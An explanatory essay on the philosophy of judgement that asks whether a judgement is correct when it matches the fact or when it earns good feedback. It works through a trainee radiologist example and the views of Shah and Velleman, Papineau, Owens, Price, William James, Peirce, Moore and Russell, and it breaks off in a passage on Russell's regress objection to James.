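# What makes a judgement correct: matching the fact or the feedback it earns

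## The question, and one example that shows it

A judgement is the inner act or state of taking something to be so, for example that it is raining, that a signature is a forgery or that a patient has cancer. Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgement correct. On one account, a judgement is correct when the facts are as the person takes them to be. On a rival account, it is correct when it earns something such as success, reward or other people's agreement. The question belongs to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief. It also arises whenever someone trains a judge by rewarding its answers, whether the judge is a medical student, a pigeon or a language model (a computer program that learns to produce text).

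Philosophers from antiquity to Bertrand Russell wrote theories of judgement. Ball, in *Judgment*, says the topic declined in the late twentieth century, when most of the field turned to belief, and has recently returned. Much of the work on correctness is therefore about belief. One can believe for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia and judge it only when the question comes up. This difference matters little here, because what one judges and what one believes are the same sort of thing, something true or false.

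### A trainee reads a scan

A trainee radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and sees a pale patch with ragged edges. She judges it to be a malignant tumour and says so in her report. Her supervisor reads the report and either praises her or tells her off for mistaking ordinary dense tissue for cancer. Whatever he thinks, a surgeon takes a biopsy, a small sample of the patch, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The example is invented, but *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* describes a similar routine during residency, a young doctor's years of hospital training, in which a staff radiologist signs off the trainee's reports and corrects the errors.

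We can assess her judgement in two ways. On the match standard, it is correct if and only if things are as she judged them to be. On the feedback standard, we assess it by the feedback she receives, which for now means the supervisor's reaction.

| Case | The patch | The supervisor | Match standard | Feedback standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and praised | tumour | praises her | correct | correct |
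| True and blamed | tumour | tells her off | correct | incorrect |
| False and praised | harmless | praises her | incorrect | correct |
| False and blamed | harmless | tells her off | incorrect | incorrect |

The two standards lead to different verdicts only when a true judgement earns blame or a false one earns praise. If the supervisor never makes a mistake, those cases never arise, and even years of watching the department would give no reason to prefer either standard.

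Real supervisors make mistakes. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) report missed-finding rates of 5.7% for specialists and 7.6% for residents, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups' errors. According to the *Correction* to the paper, there were also 32 overcalls (reports of a finding that was not there) in 1,006 radiographs. These figures don't count how often specialists overruled residents who were right, but with error rates that close, it would be surprising if that never happened.

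The supervisor need not be mistaken in praising a false judgement, since he may be praising how the trainee reached it. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, distinguishes the correctness of a belief from its rationality, so a correct belief can be irrational and an incorrect one rational. If the trainee compared the patch with last year's image and ruled out the usual harmless explanations, she judged reasonably even if the sample turns out to be scar tissue. If she took it for a tumour after one bored glance, she judged unreasonably even if the sample shows she was right. The table assumes that the supervisor is reacting to her verdict rather than to how she reached it.

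### What she judges and what she writes

The tissue's condition was fixed before anyone looked at it. This is an independent fact, meaning one that does not depend on the judgement about it or on how anyone receives that judgement. The German logician Gottlob Frege made the same distinction in a draft reply to a 1914 letter, quoted in van der Schaar's *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (2018). He wrote that judging is an inner mental process, but whether something is true is independent of the person who knows it.

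The biopsy result is distinct from the fact. A needle can miss the lump, and then the pathologist reports healthy tissue in a woman who has cancer. Once the result reaches the trainee, it is also feedback, which includes anything that comes back to her after she responds: reward, approval, correction, practical success or failure. Some facts are not independent of feedback. If the trainee judges that her supervisor will like the report, his reaction is both the fact she is judging and the feedback she receives, so matching the fact is hard to tell from getting a good reception.

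The content of a judgement is what would have to be the case for it to be true. "There is a tumour in the left breast" is a content, but "a tumour" on its own is not. Suppose her report reads "suspicious patch, biopsy advised", and the patch turns out to be scar tissue. If she judged that the patch was a tumour, she was wrong. If she judged only that it looked enough like a tumour to need a biopsy, she may still have been right. So we can't apply the match standard until we know which content she had in mind.

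She may also be uncertain. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and her credence that there is a tumour might be 0.7. That credence is neither true nor false, whatever the pathologist finds, but if there is a tumour, it is more accurate than a credence of 0.3.

Her report is a response, an outward act (an answer, a call, a movement) that usually expresses a judgement but may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes assertions as the natural expressions of cognitive attitudes, such as belief. But she might lie, writing "clear" when she is sure that the patch is a tumour, to hide the fact that she missed it last year. Owens points out that liars make genuine assertions, with the aim of asserting something false.

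The trainee might also guess. Owens imagines a quiz with a million dollars at stake that asks whether the earth's population is above 7 billion. A contestant with no idea should still say yes, because she can't win without answering. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Ball sets out, holds that such a guess is not a judgement, because judging means trying to answer competently and reliably as well as correctly. Sosa also excludes the athlete who mutters "you can do it" before a race, because the athlete is trying to gain confidence rather than to get anything right. Or the trainee might write what she thinks will please her supervisor. She has noticed that the supervisor forgives false alarms but never a missed cancer, so she writes "tumour" under anything pale.

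Feedback affects responses more directly than it affects judgements. If someone offers her a thousand pounds to write "clear", she can do it at once, but the same offer for judging the patch clear gives her, at most, a reason to try. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives a similar case, a large reward for believing that today is not sunny, though it also reports that some philosophers think people do weigh other aims against truth when they form beliefs.

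The British philosopher Michael Dummett, in a passage quoted on the online wiki nLab, put the outward act of assertion first and took judgement to be assertion turned inward. Philosophers also disagree about who can judge. Sosa ties judgement to affirming and denies it to animals without language. Ball compares this with a view on which judging is the activation of a belief, which does not require language. Defining judgement loosely as "taking something to be so" leaves the question open, which is useful when some of the learners in question are animals or machines.

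### Three questions in one

The question "Is correctness about truth or about results?" can be about what makes a judgement correct, whether a correct judgement is worth having, or how a learner comes to judge correctly. People easily confuse these questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A correct judgement may not be worth having. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, describes a man called John who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. A simple test would detect it, but John feels well and skips the test, which spares him the distress of finding out. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong in believing that he is healthy, but grants that the belief is incorrect, by which he means that it is false. Conversely, if the tumour in the trainee's report is untreatable, her true judgement may do nobody any good, but it is still true. Hazlett (2018),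 in *Correctness and Goodness*, defends the general claim that truth is the correctness condition for belief and assertion, and that this does not imply that true beliefs and assertions are good.

True beliefs are mostly useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* remarks that even making breakfast takes a great many of them. This usefulness is instrumental value, the value a thing has because it brings about something else worth having, as opposed to final value, which a thing has for its own sake. The exceptions are truths that nobody cares about, such as how many grains of sand lie on some beach, and truths one would rather not hear, such as the ending of a film one is about to see. These exceptions count against the idea that every true judgement is worth having, but they give no reason to call a true judgement about the sand incorrect.

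Philosophers disagree about how much "correct" implies about what anyone ought to do. Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, holds that a correct act meets a standard, so one may perform it but need not, and that one ought not to perform an incorrect act. Papineau denies that even this prohibition applies in John's case. Yet the two agree about which beliefs are correct and what correctness consists in.

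The reverse inference is no better. The supervisor's praise is worth having and may get the trainee her next job, but a defender of the feedback standard still needs a further argument to get from "this judgement is beneficial" to "this judgement is correct".

Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (2017). The specialists said it is often not obvious whether a reading was correct. They said they learned a lot from meetings where they saw the results of biopsies they had done in recent weeks and heard from pathologists whether a lesion was benign or malignant. That radiologists learn from feedback might suggest that being correct just means doing what the feedback teaches.

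But the radiologists seem to have gone to those meetings to find out whether they had been right, which a colleague's earlier nod had evidently not settled. The feedback theorist can reply that the pathologist's word is just weightier feedback. The facts about learning fit both descriptions. The match standard also doesn't explain how anyone learns to meet it, because radiologists can use the tissue to correct their judgements only after someone has removed and examined it.

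### Kinds of feedback

How often the two standards disagree, and over which judgements, depends on the kind of feedback.

A judgement succeeds in practice when acting on it turns out well. If the surgeon removes the patch and the patient stays well for thirty years, the patient might have done just as well had the patch been harmless all along, so a good outcome can follow a false judgement. This can happen systematically. The entry on value in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes creatures that respond to any sudden sound with the belief that a predator is near. Most of those beliefs are false, but the mechanism still greatly helps the creatures survive as long as it catches the real predators. Practical success depends on the facts, but also on how much harm each error does, and some errors do almost none.

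Another person's approval depends on the facts only through what that person thinks, so it goes wrong when the approver is mistaken or wants something other than the truth. One radiologist interviewed by Tavakoli Taba and colleagues liked to consult colleagues on unclear cases, even when they were no more expert, to see whether there was "a match-up". This is sensible because agreement between two people who looked separately is some evidence. The Australian screening programme relies on the same idea. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's answer, and a third decides if they disagree. The third reader's decision settles what the programme does next, but it doesn't determine whether the woman has cancer, and three readers who trained under the same supervisor may well miss the same things.

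The remaining kind of feedback is a score computed from the true answer. Suppose the trainee practises on old mammograms for which the hospital has biopsy results on file, and a program compares her answers with the file. If each match earns one point, the two standards agree on every case, apart from errors in the file. But a score of this kind can also give her a reason to answer differently from what she believes. Suppose the program takes off ten points for a missed tumour and one for a false alarm, and her credence in a tumour is 0.3. By answering "clear" she expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, and by answering "tumour" she expects to lose 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She therefore does better to answer "tumour", as she would at any credence above 1/11, or about 0.09. A hospital might have excellent reasons to score her like this, but it should not read her answers as a record of what she thinks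 is there.

### Three positions

Under the match standard, her judgement is correct if and only if things are as she judged them to be, whatever anyone thought of it. Under the feedback standard, one should assess her judgement by the feedback or consequences it brings. William James's theory of truth is the most famous relative of this idea. A third position uses both, with feedback determining what a judgement is about and the fact then determining whether the judgement is correct.

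The trainee's report of a "suspicious patch" shows why someone might hold this last view. Years of correction from supervisors may have given her word "suspicious" its meaning, so that it picks out one sort of patch and not another. If so, past feedback helped determine what she judged this morning, but her supervisor's opinion of this morning's report still doesn't affect whether she was right.

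## The case that a judgement is correct when it matches the fact

Philosophers usually write the match standard as the truth norm: a belief that p is correct if and only if p, where p stands for any statement. For example, the belief that there is a tumour in the left breast is correct if and only if there is a tumour in the left breast. This condition includes neither the supervisor's opinion nor the good or harm that the belief does.

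Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, hold both judgements and beliefs to the norm that they are correct only when they match the fact. A false belief is still a belief, and the norm applies to it just as a speed limit applies to drivers who break it.

To hold that a belief is correct when it matches the fact, it is enough to accept every sentence of the form "p is true if and only if p", such as "it is true that snow is white if and only if snow is white". The norm doesn't need a theory in which beliefs resemble facts as pictures resemble things. Deflationism is the view that there is little more to truth than this formula, and Shah and Velleman think their norm may be compatible with it. The formula gives each belief its own standard, and a single general rule is to assess any belief by the standard the formula gives it. Their reservation is that a belief, unlike a sentence,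 has no words to copy into the formula, so someone must first state correctly what the person believes. Shah and Velleman leave open whether a deflationist can explain what makes that statement correct without a richer notion of truth. This difficulty concerns how beliefs get their content, and once the content is given, the match standard requires only the formula.

### An aim, a concept, a basic norm or a function

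Bernard Williams coined the slogan "belief aims at truth" in 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and philosophers have since interpreted it in several ways.

David Velleman at first took the idea that belief aims at truth almost literally. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a handout for a course on epistemic normativity, sets out his early view. To accept something is to regard it as true, which people also do when they assume or imagine things. An acceptance is a belief when something that tracks the truth helps to determine whether the person takes it up, keeps it or drops it. This may be her own intention to accept only truths, or a mental mechanism that natural selection or education has shaped to track the truth. An engineer who assumes for a calculation that a lorry weighs forty tonnes will keep the assumption as long as it is useful,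 so it is not a belief. Velleman thought the aim also explained correctness, since a false belief misses what it aims at. His later co-author Nishi Shah objected that how people regulate an attitude need not determine how it ought to turn out, and Velleman stopped deriving the standard of correctness from the aim.

Their joint paper instead makes the standard part of the concept of belief, so that thinking of a state as a belief includes counting it as correct if and only if it is true. They separately require that the state respond to evidence to some extent. Allan Gibbard defends a stronger truth norm for belief, on which one should believe whatever is true.

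Ralph Wedgwood writes that beliefs are "not little archers armed with little bows and arrows", in a passage quoted in Whiting's *Truth*. He treats the slogan that belief aims at truth as a metaphor for the norm that a belief is correct when it is true. He takes this norm to be basic, and thinks norms of rationality and knowledge follow from it. He locates it in the nature of belief, and a thing's nature can include what our concept of it does not. Being H2O is part of water's nature, for example, but people had the concept of water long before anyone knew that.

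On the remaining reading, the function of the belief system is to produce true beliefs. Papineau holds that each desire has the function of bringing about a particular result, such as getting food, whereas beliefs have the function of carrying information about the environment, so that whichever desire is active leads to an action that will satisfy it. False beliefs serve this function badly. But he takes a claim about function to be a claim about what selection favoured in the past, and such claims don't tell anyone what to do. Selection also gave humans hormones that make them aggressive in competition, and it doesn't follow that they ought to be aggressive.

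These philosophers disagree about why truth is the standard and whether anyone is obliged to meet it, but they would all mark the trainee's report the same way. Others think truth isn't enough to make a belief correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Timothy Williamson's case of a man at a zoo who sees a zebra and believes it is one, unaware that most of the other animals are farm animals in disguise. His belief is true and reasonable, but he doesn't know that the animal is a zebra, and Williamson considers the belief defective for that reason. If Williamson is right, the match standard is incomplete, though a belief would still have to be true to be correct, because nobody can know a falsehood.

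### From "should I believe it?" to "is it so?"

The best-known argument for the truth norm starts from how people decide what to believe. Shah and Velleman imagine someone who hears the president assert that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction and wonders, "Should I believe that?" She will at once start thinking about whether Iraq has the weapons, and her answer will also settle what to believe. Shah calls this transparency, and in *How Truth Governs Belief* (2003) he adds that the person doesn't need a linking premise, such as that believing truths is good, to get from one answer to the other.

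Supposing and imagining differ from judging. A detective may suppose that the butler did it to see what would follow, even if she has evidence that the butler is innocent.

Someone who thinks belief is simply a state that tracks the truth might expect to explain transparency easily. Shah replies with a dilemma about wishful thinking. A man who longs for promotion may come to believe that his manager admires him, largely because he wants it to be true. If evidence must completely control a state for it to count as a belief, he doesn't believe it, which is hard to accept. If partial control is enough, he does believe it, but then it is unclear why anyone deliberating about what to believe should attend to truth alone, since a state that evidence and wishes both influence would leave room for both in their reasoning.

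Shah answers that a person who asks herself whether to believe something uses the concept of belief, which includes the standard of truth. She therefore already takes the belief to be correct only if it is true. The man who drifts into thinking that his manager admires him never asks whether to believe it, so he never applies the standard, and his wishes can influence what he believes.

Transparency doesn't describe how wishful thinkers got their beliefs, but it does seem to hold once they ask what to believe, because the wishful thinker can't then say "she admires me, since I'd like her to" and carry on as before. Shah and Velleman allow that wishes can sway even careful deliberation, as long as the person doesn't acknowledge their influence. They also allow that deliberation can fail, as when someone concludes that her plane won't crash but finds that she still believes it will. Transparency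 is thus a claim about which considerations a person can openly count in favour of a belief, and it is compatible with a great deal of irrationality.

*Belief Without Evidence* (2005), a blog post, objects that transparency holds only if one artificially restricts what counts as deliberating about belief. Pascal argued in his wager that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if God exists, which looks like a counterexample. Shah and Velleman answer that deliberating whether to believe something means trying to arrive at the belief just by answering that question. Pascal's reasoning leaves a person convinced that believing would benefit her, and she then has to take steps to bring the belief about, as Pascal recognised. The reply describes Pascal fairly, but it relies on the definition. In a looser sense of "deliberate", people plainly deliberate about whether to get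 themselves to believe things, and they weigh the advantages and disadvantages when they do.

A more serious difficulty for Shah's explanation is that people can knowingly break norms they accept. McHugh and Whiting's *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief* mentions someone who accepts that one should assert only truths but tells a falsehood to make somebody happy. The handout has a similar example from chess. Whether a bishop move is correct doesn't settle whether to make it, since several moves may be correct, or the player may have a good reason to cheat. If the truth norm worked like these norms, a person could accept it and still decide to believe a falsehood for some benefit. She can't, at least not just by deliberating, so something more than accepting a norm must be involved.

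Shah and Velleman say that affirming something counts as judging only if one is trying to get right whether it is so. Affirming it regardless of whether it is true is story-telling or conjecture. On this account, someone who stops caring about the truth has stopped judging, rather than broken a rule of judging. This makes truth sound more like an aim of judgement than a norm for it, and the dispute between these two explanations of transparency continues. Sullivan-Bissett assumes that transparency is real and examines the explanations for it. The choice between the match standard and the feedback standard depends little on which explanation is right. On either one, the person deliberating is asking whether the thing is so, and what she would gain by believing it is a separate question.

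Shah and Velleman accept that practical reasons can settle whether to believe a conclusion or treat it as a hypothesis until it has been checked. If there may be a predator in the shadows, it is better to believe there is one than to go on testing, whereas someone who thinks he has proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, should only suspect it. Someone who adds up a column of figures and gets 1,234 has the same choice about the total. The consequences of a mistake affect when it is sensible to stop checking, but not whether the column adds up to 1,234.

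The argument from transparency concerns creatures that can ask themselves what to believe. Toddlers and animals can't, but Shah and Velleman count them as believers who don't know they have beliefs. We apply the standard of matching the fact to their beliefs whenever we think of them as beliefs.

### A prize for believing

*Inquiry and Deliberation* (2005), from the same blog, describes an offer of a million dollars for believing that the world is flat. The money is irrelevant when one asks oneself what to believe. Likewise, the trainee could write "clear" to earn a thousand pounds but couldn't judge the patch clear for that reason.

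A prize for believing that the world is flat makes it no more likely that the world is flat. So a person can't cite the prize as a ground for that belief, in the way that she can cite photographs from orbit as a ground for believing that the world is round. If what a belief earns made it correct, the prize would be an excellent ground. So, contrary to the feedback standard, what a belief earns doesn't make it correct.

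The weak point is the phrase "a ground for believing". *Reasons for Belief* (2005), which defends reasons for belief unconnected with truth, quotes Alan Musgrave on an ambiguity in the word "belief". It can mean the thing believed or the state of believing it. The prize is no reason to think that the world is flat, but it may be a perfectly good reason to be in the state of thinking so. Philosophers who accept such reasons are called pragmatists here, and their opponents, who accept only evidence, are called evidentialists. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) thinks that this dispute depends on the right explanation of transparency, which makes the prize less of an independent argument than it looks.

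Williams tried to show that lacking a reason isn't the only thing that prevents people from believing at will. In a passage that Owens quotes, he argues that if someone could knowingly acquire a belief at will, whether or not it was true, it is unclear that she could think of it beforehand as a belief, as something meant to represent how things are. Owens illustrates this kind of impossibility with football. Someone offers a player a million dollars to shoot at the goal by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands. He can throw the ball into the stands, but he can't be shooting at the goal when he does it. Owens doubts that belief has a purpose in this way, though he grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't acquire a belief just by reflecting on how desirable it would be to have it.

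People's inability to believe for money may be a limit of psychology or a limit of reasons. To show why the difference matters, Papineau imagines people offered a valuable bet that they won't blink when an object flies at their eye, when not blinking would do no harm. Everybody blinks and loses. It hardly follows that they ought to have blinked, or that blinking was in any sense the right response. If people can't believe for money only because they evolved that way, their inability is a fact about human psychology, and we can infer very little from it about correctness.

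Suppose someone is offered a million dollars to believe that the world is flat, and a pill would make her sincerely believe it without doing her any other harm. She has a strong reason to take the pill, and may be wise to take it, but her belief would still be incorrect. The bribe argument therefore doesn't need the claim that people are unable to believe something for money, and it is most convincing without that claim. The belief is also incorrect if one accepts the pragmatists' view of reasons. Maguire and Woods, for example, think that only practical reasons settle what one ought to believe, yet they allow that belief has its own standard of correctness.

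A feedback theorist can answer that a bribe is not the kind of practical success that tests a belief, and that a navigator who relied on the flat-earth belief would soon get into trouble. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the relevant results depend heavily on the shape of the earth. Whether a belief will have good results is also a question of fact, a point that Bertrand Russell used against William James.

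### What speakers need in order to disagree

Transparency and the bribe both concern one person making up her mind. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), Huw Price bases his argument for a norm of truth on exchanges between people. He asks us to imagine speakers who follow only two norms when they say how things are. They say only what they believe, and they believe only what they have adequate grounds for by their own standards, so they treat one another's remarks purely as reports of opinion.

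Suppose two radiologists in this community look at the same mammogram. One sincerely says there is a tumour, and the other sincerely says there isn't. Both have grounds, since they trained in different hospitals and learned to look for different signs. Each has learned something about her colleague, but neither has done anything the other could object to, so the conversation can end there, as it would if they had ordered different dishes.

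Under a norm of truth, a speaker is at fault if things are not as she says, however sincere she is and however good her grounds. A radiologist who thinks there is a tumour must then think that a colleague who denies it is mistaken, and the colleague must think the same of her. This gives them a reason to settle the question by looking again or sending for a biopsy. Price concludes that speakers need a norm of truth, in addition to norms of sincerity and warrant, for their differences to count as disagreements.

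The imagined speakers may not be quite so helpless. A radiologist who hears a colleague report the opposite opinion might look again out of curiosity about what he has noticed. But if she looks again because she may be wrong about the patient, she already holds her opinion to the norm that Price wants to add. Without that worry, it is hard to see why her colleague's opinion should make her look again.

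A norm of agreement, under which the community blames anyone who departs from the majority view, is a more interesting rival because it would give speakers something to argue about. But it would give the wrong results. A lone radiologist who spotted a tumour that the rest of her department had missed would be at fault until she persuaded her colleagues. And nobody in the department could sensibly wonder whether they had all been wrong about a patient.

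Shah and Velleman reject the proposal that a belief is correct when the person has formed it by sound procedures, though this might seem a better replacement for truth than majority opinion. They object that the procedures have too little in common. Mathematicians prove theorems, doctors run tests, and everyone expects the sun to rise because it always has. The natural explanation for why these all count as sound is that they are ways of finding out what is true, which means truth is still the standard.

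Price's argument supports the match standard less than it may seem to, because he explains the norm of truth by its benefits. The norm leads speakers to argue, and arguing improves their opinions. He doesn't think they need a theory of how opinions correspond to facts. His account fits the thin formula at the start of this section, but it also uses practical results to explain why people have the norm at all. Under that norm, a useful opinion can still be wrong.

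### Must one believe every truth?

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2007 that nobody has stated the truth norm acceptably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their main objections. One version of the norm is "you ought to believe that p if and only if p". This requires everyone to believe every truth, including truths too long for a human mind and truths that would stop being true if anyone believed them, such as "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". If p is false, the norm implies only that you have no obligation to believe p, so it doesn't forbid you from believing it.

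Whiting holds that one may do what is correct but need not, and so replaces "ought" with "may": one may believe that p if and only if p. This rule forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe every truth. Whiting compares beliefs with maps. A London transport map that put Waterloo on the Victoria line would be bad, but the real one is no worse for leaving out Chicago.

A case similar to the rain example also seems to be a problem for Whiting. Suppose that dogs bark but I do not believe that they do. The statement "dogs bark and I do not believe that dogs bark" is then true, so on his view I may believe it. But if I did believe it, it would be false, and I would be believing something I may not believe. Whiting replies that the permission lasts only as long as the statement is true, and it is never true while I believe it. I therefore have a permission I can't use, which he thinks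 is harmless because "may" doesn't imply "can".

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss raise a different problem, which McHugh and Whiting describe. To follow a rule that permits believing only truths, a person would first have to find out whether a claim is true, and by then she already has a belief about it. The usual reply is that the rule guides people indirectly, since someone who wants to avoid error can consult experts or consider alternatives before she makes up her mind.

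All of these objections concern duties and permissions. The original formula, that a belief that p is correct if and only if p, contains neither "ought" nor "may". The objections therefore count against particular accounts of what correctness requires of people, but not against the formula's account of which beliefs are correct.

### Weighing truth against other aims

Owens argues against the idea that believers aim at truth. People weigh their aims against each other. A collector of Penny Black stamps wants to avoid fakes, but he also wants some stamps, so at some point he decides he has checked enough and buys. Guessing works the same way. If a quiz contestant has a million dollars at stake and no idea of the world's population, it makes sense for him to guess.

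She should not believe her guess. If believing were a pursuit of truth in the ordinary sense, her interest in avoiding a false belief about population would have to outweigh the money. Owens finds that absurd, since nobody cares that much about demography and even a 0.1% chance of the prize is worth $1,000 on average. Yet a reasonable contestant makes her guess and still has no opinion. The collector can get himself to buy by reflecting that it is time he did, but she can't get herself to believe an answer that way.

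The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies from defenders of the aim. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues that people do weigh the aim of belief against their other aims. Shah and Velleman point out that guessing is an act and believing is a state, so we should expect people to control their guesses more directly. This reply helps less with judgement, which they also regard as an act. Sosa could say that judging requires more than trying to be right, so the contestant's guess was not a judgement.

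The match standard doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument. Owens accepts that truth may be the standard of correctness for belief, but suspects that saying belief has an aim merely restates that standard. If he is right, the reading Velleman first defended fails, but the other readings remain.

### If "correct" only describes

Papineau's objection goes further, because he denies that belief has any norms of its own. He agrees that people often ought to seek the truth. Doctors have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases, and Papineau wants accurate information about Tottenham Hotspur's fixtures. But he takes these to be ordinary moral and personal reasons. Drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, but nobody concludes that there is a special "automotive" kind of obligation. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when no ordinary reason applies, as with the number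 of blades of grass on his lawn.

Papineau also asks how a special norm of belief would combine with everything else that matters. John, the man with untreatable cancer, avoids great distress by not taking the test. If his false belief were a special kind of offence, we could ask how serious it would have to be to outweigh that distress, and he thinks that question has no sensible answer.

An obvious response is that people criticise beliefs as "unjustified" or "irrational" whether or not anything depends on them. Papineau compares this with chess. An onlooker may say that moving the queen is your best move, but if you don't care about winning and a win would badly upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to move the queen. "Best" presupposes that the aim is to win. Similarly, "unjustified" presupposes that error is worth avoiding, which it usually is.

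Papineau is also unconvinced that having beliefs requires sensitivity to a norm of truth. He imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose mental states have the function of tracking the truth, and arise from perception and guide action much as ours do. The community has no general social requirement that these states be true. He argues that schmelievers do nothing wrong by lacking this requirement, except when they are mistaken about something that matters for ordinary reasons.

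Defenders of special norms can resist at several points, for instance by denying that schmelievers believe anything, but the match standard doesn't depend on their success. A botanist who calls a plant a fern is classifying it, not prescribing anything. "Correct" may likewise just sort judgements into those that match the facts and those that don't. McHugh and Whiting report that several philosophers take this view, and Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, keep correctness separate from both prescription and evaluation. On this view, John's belief that he is healthy is incorrect, but he has no duty to give it up. The schmelievers' states are also correct or incorrect, whether or not schmelievers ever criticise one another for error.

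Papineau's account is even compatible with something like transparency. To guide action well, beliefs have to respond to the environment rather than to what the believer would like, so selection would favour creatures that can't simply believe what they please. That would explain why offering a prize for a belief does so little to produce it, without assuming that anyone has an obligation to believe truly.

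This defence leaves the match standard with rather little content. If "incorrect" is only a variant on "false", as Papineau says, hardly anyone will deny that false beliefs are incorrect. The standard still rules out the idea that a warm reception can make a judgement correct. But someone who cares about feedback can accept the classification and ask why people should assess judgements by it, when they want their judgements to bring them health, money or a quiet life.

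## The case that a judgement is to be assessed by what it earns

Philosophers who assess judgements by their results defend several different claims, though none of them thinks that a supervisor's praise can make a patch malignant. William James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, held that truth consists in what works. Stephen Stich doubted that truth is worth much, without redefining it, and so ranked ways of thinking by their consequences. Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, accept that belief has its own standard of correctness, but deny that this standard settles what anyone ought to believe. An objection that refutes James's claim may not apply to Stich's or to Maguire and Woods's.

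### Truth as what pays

James was an American psychologist and philosopher, and the lecture is from his book *Pragmatism*. Earlier in the book he calls an idea true when it proves good in the way of belief. In the lecture he accepts the dictionary's definition, that true ideas agree with reality, and says pragmatists and their opponents disagree only about what "agreement" and "reality" mean. On the popular view, a true idea copies the thing it is about. An idea of a clock's face may copy the dial, but most people who believe the clock has a spring have nothing in mind that resembles the spring.

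James proposes that an idea agrees with reality when it guides a person successfully. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path, thinks there is a house at the end of it, follows it and saves himself. James calls an idea "true" for starting a process like this and "useful" for what it has done when the process is complete. He therefore thinks that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing.

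Most people never check most of what they believe. James compares beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them. People who have never been to Japan believe that it exists because this fits with everything else they know. James counts such beliefs as true because people could verify them, but he adds that this system of credit would collapse if nobody had ever verified anything directly.

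James famously says that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", but he immediately adds that he means expedient in the long run and on the whole. If the trainee's supervisor praises her for finding a tumour in harmless tissue, her judgement is expedient only until the biopsy comes back. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was expedient for centuries, but James still calls it false, strictly speaking, because later experience went beyond it. He was angry with critics who thought he would call any pleasant belief true. He thought a belief had to fit both what the senses show and what people have already verified, which leaves little room for choice.

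James's theory is strongest as a challenge to the match standard. Under that standard, the judgement "there is a tumour" is correct if and only if there is a tumour, but the standard does not explain what difference its being correct makes to anyone. James can answer that a person who acts on the judgement will find what she expects when the surgeon takes the sample. If two judgements would never lead anyone to different experiences, it is hard to say what could make one correct and the other incorrect.

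Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, gave personal benefit no such role. *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* (1914), a doctoral thesis from the University of Illinois, discusses his objections to what his would-be disciples had made of his doctrine. Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end, so a belief that comforts everyone can be false. But he needs a reason to expect investigators to agree on "tumour" rather than something else, and the obvious reason is that there was a tumour.

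John Dewey preferred to speak of warranted assertibility, the standing a claim has once inquiry has properly settled the question. A claim can gain or lose warrant over time, but its truth doesn't change in this way. A careful trainee may have warrant for "tumour" on Monday and lose it on Thursday, when the pathologist reports scar tissue. Hilary Putnam pointed out that people three thousand years ago may have had good grounds for thinking the earth was flat, but if that had been true then, the earth would since have changed its shape. Dewey could agree, because he endorsed Peirce's definition of truth and used "warrant" for what inquirers have achieved so far.

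### Useful falsehoods and useless truths

The British philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell attacked James's theory soon after the book appeared. Moore objected that some useful ideas are false and some true ideas are useless. If a man misses a train because his watch is slow, and the train later crashes, his false belief about the time has saved his life. Another man correctly believes that he had seven coins in his pocket one day last year, but this belief helps no one. Russell complained that on James's theory "A exists" could be true even if A did not exist, and he later wrote that the hypothesis of Santa Claus works perfectly well.

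James answered the worry about useless truths by arguing that almost any truth may become important one day, so it is useful to keep a stock of extra ones. He also held that an idea someone could verify is as good as one someone has verified. He says that the hundredth decimal of π is already determined, whether or not anyone has computed it, and a defender of the match standard would agree. The coins are harder for him to explain. If they have left no trace, nobody can now verify how many there were, so James seems to have to say that there is no truth about the number, even though either there were seven or there weren't.

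James can appeal to the long run to explain why some useful beliefs are still false. A slow watch may save a man by making him miss a train that crashes, but it will make him miss his next train too, and most trains don't crash. This reply works for beliefs that people act on repeatedly. But suppose a dying woman believes that her son is safe, when he was killed that morning, and she dies content an hour later. No later experience of hers will contradict the belief. James could count other people's experience, since anyone who went to look for the son would find him dead. But then the comfort the belief gave her no longer counts towards its truth, and his view becomes much closer to Peirce's.

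### Finding out whether a belief pays

Russell also thought James had made truth harder to find. He remarked that it is far easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible have been good on the whole. A further difficulty is that finding out whether a belief has good effects requires judging that it does.

Suppose the trainee wants to know whether "there is a tumour" is true. On the simple reading of James, it is true if and only if it is useful to believe. So she has to judge whether it is useful to believe. That judgement is also true only if it is useful to believe, so she needs another judgement about whether that one is useful to believe, and so on. She never reaches a judgement she can rely on without first making another.

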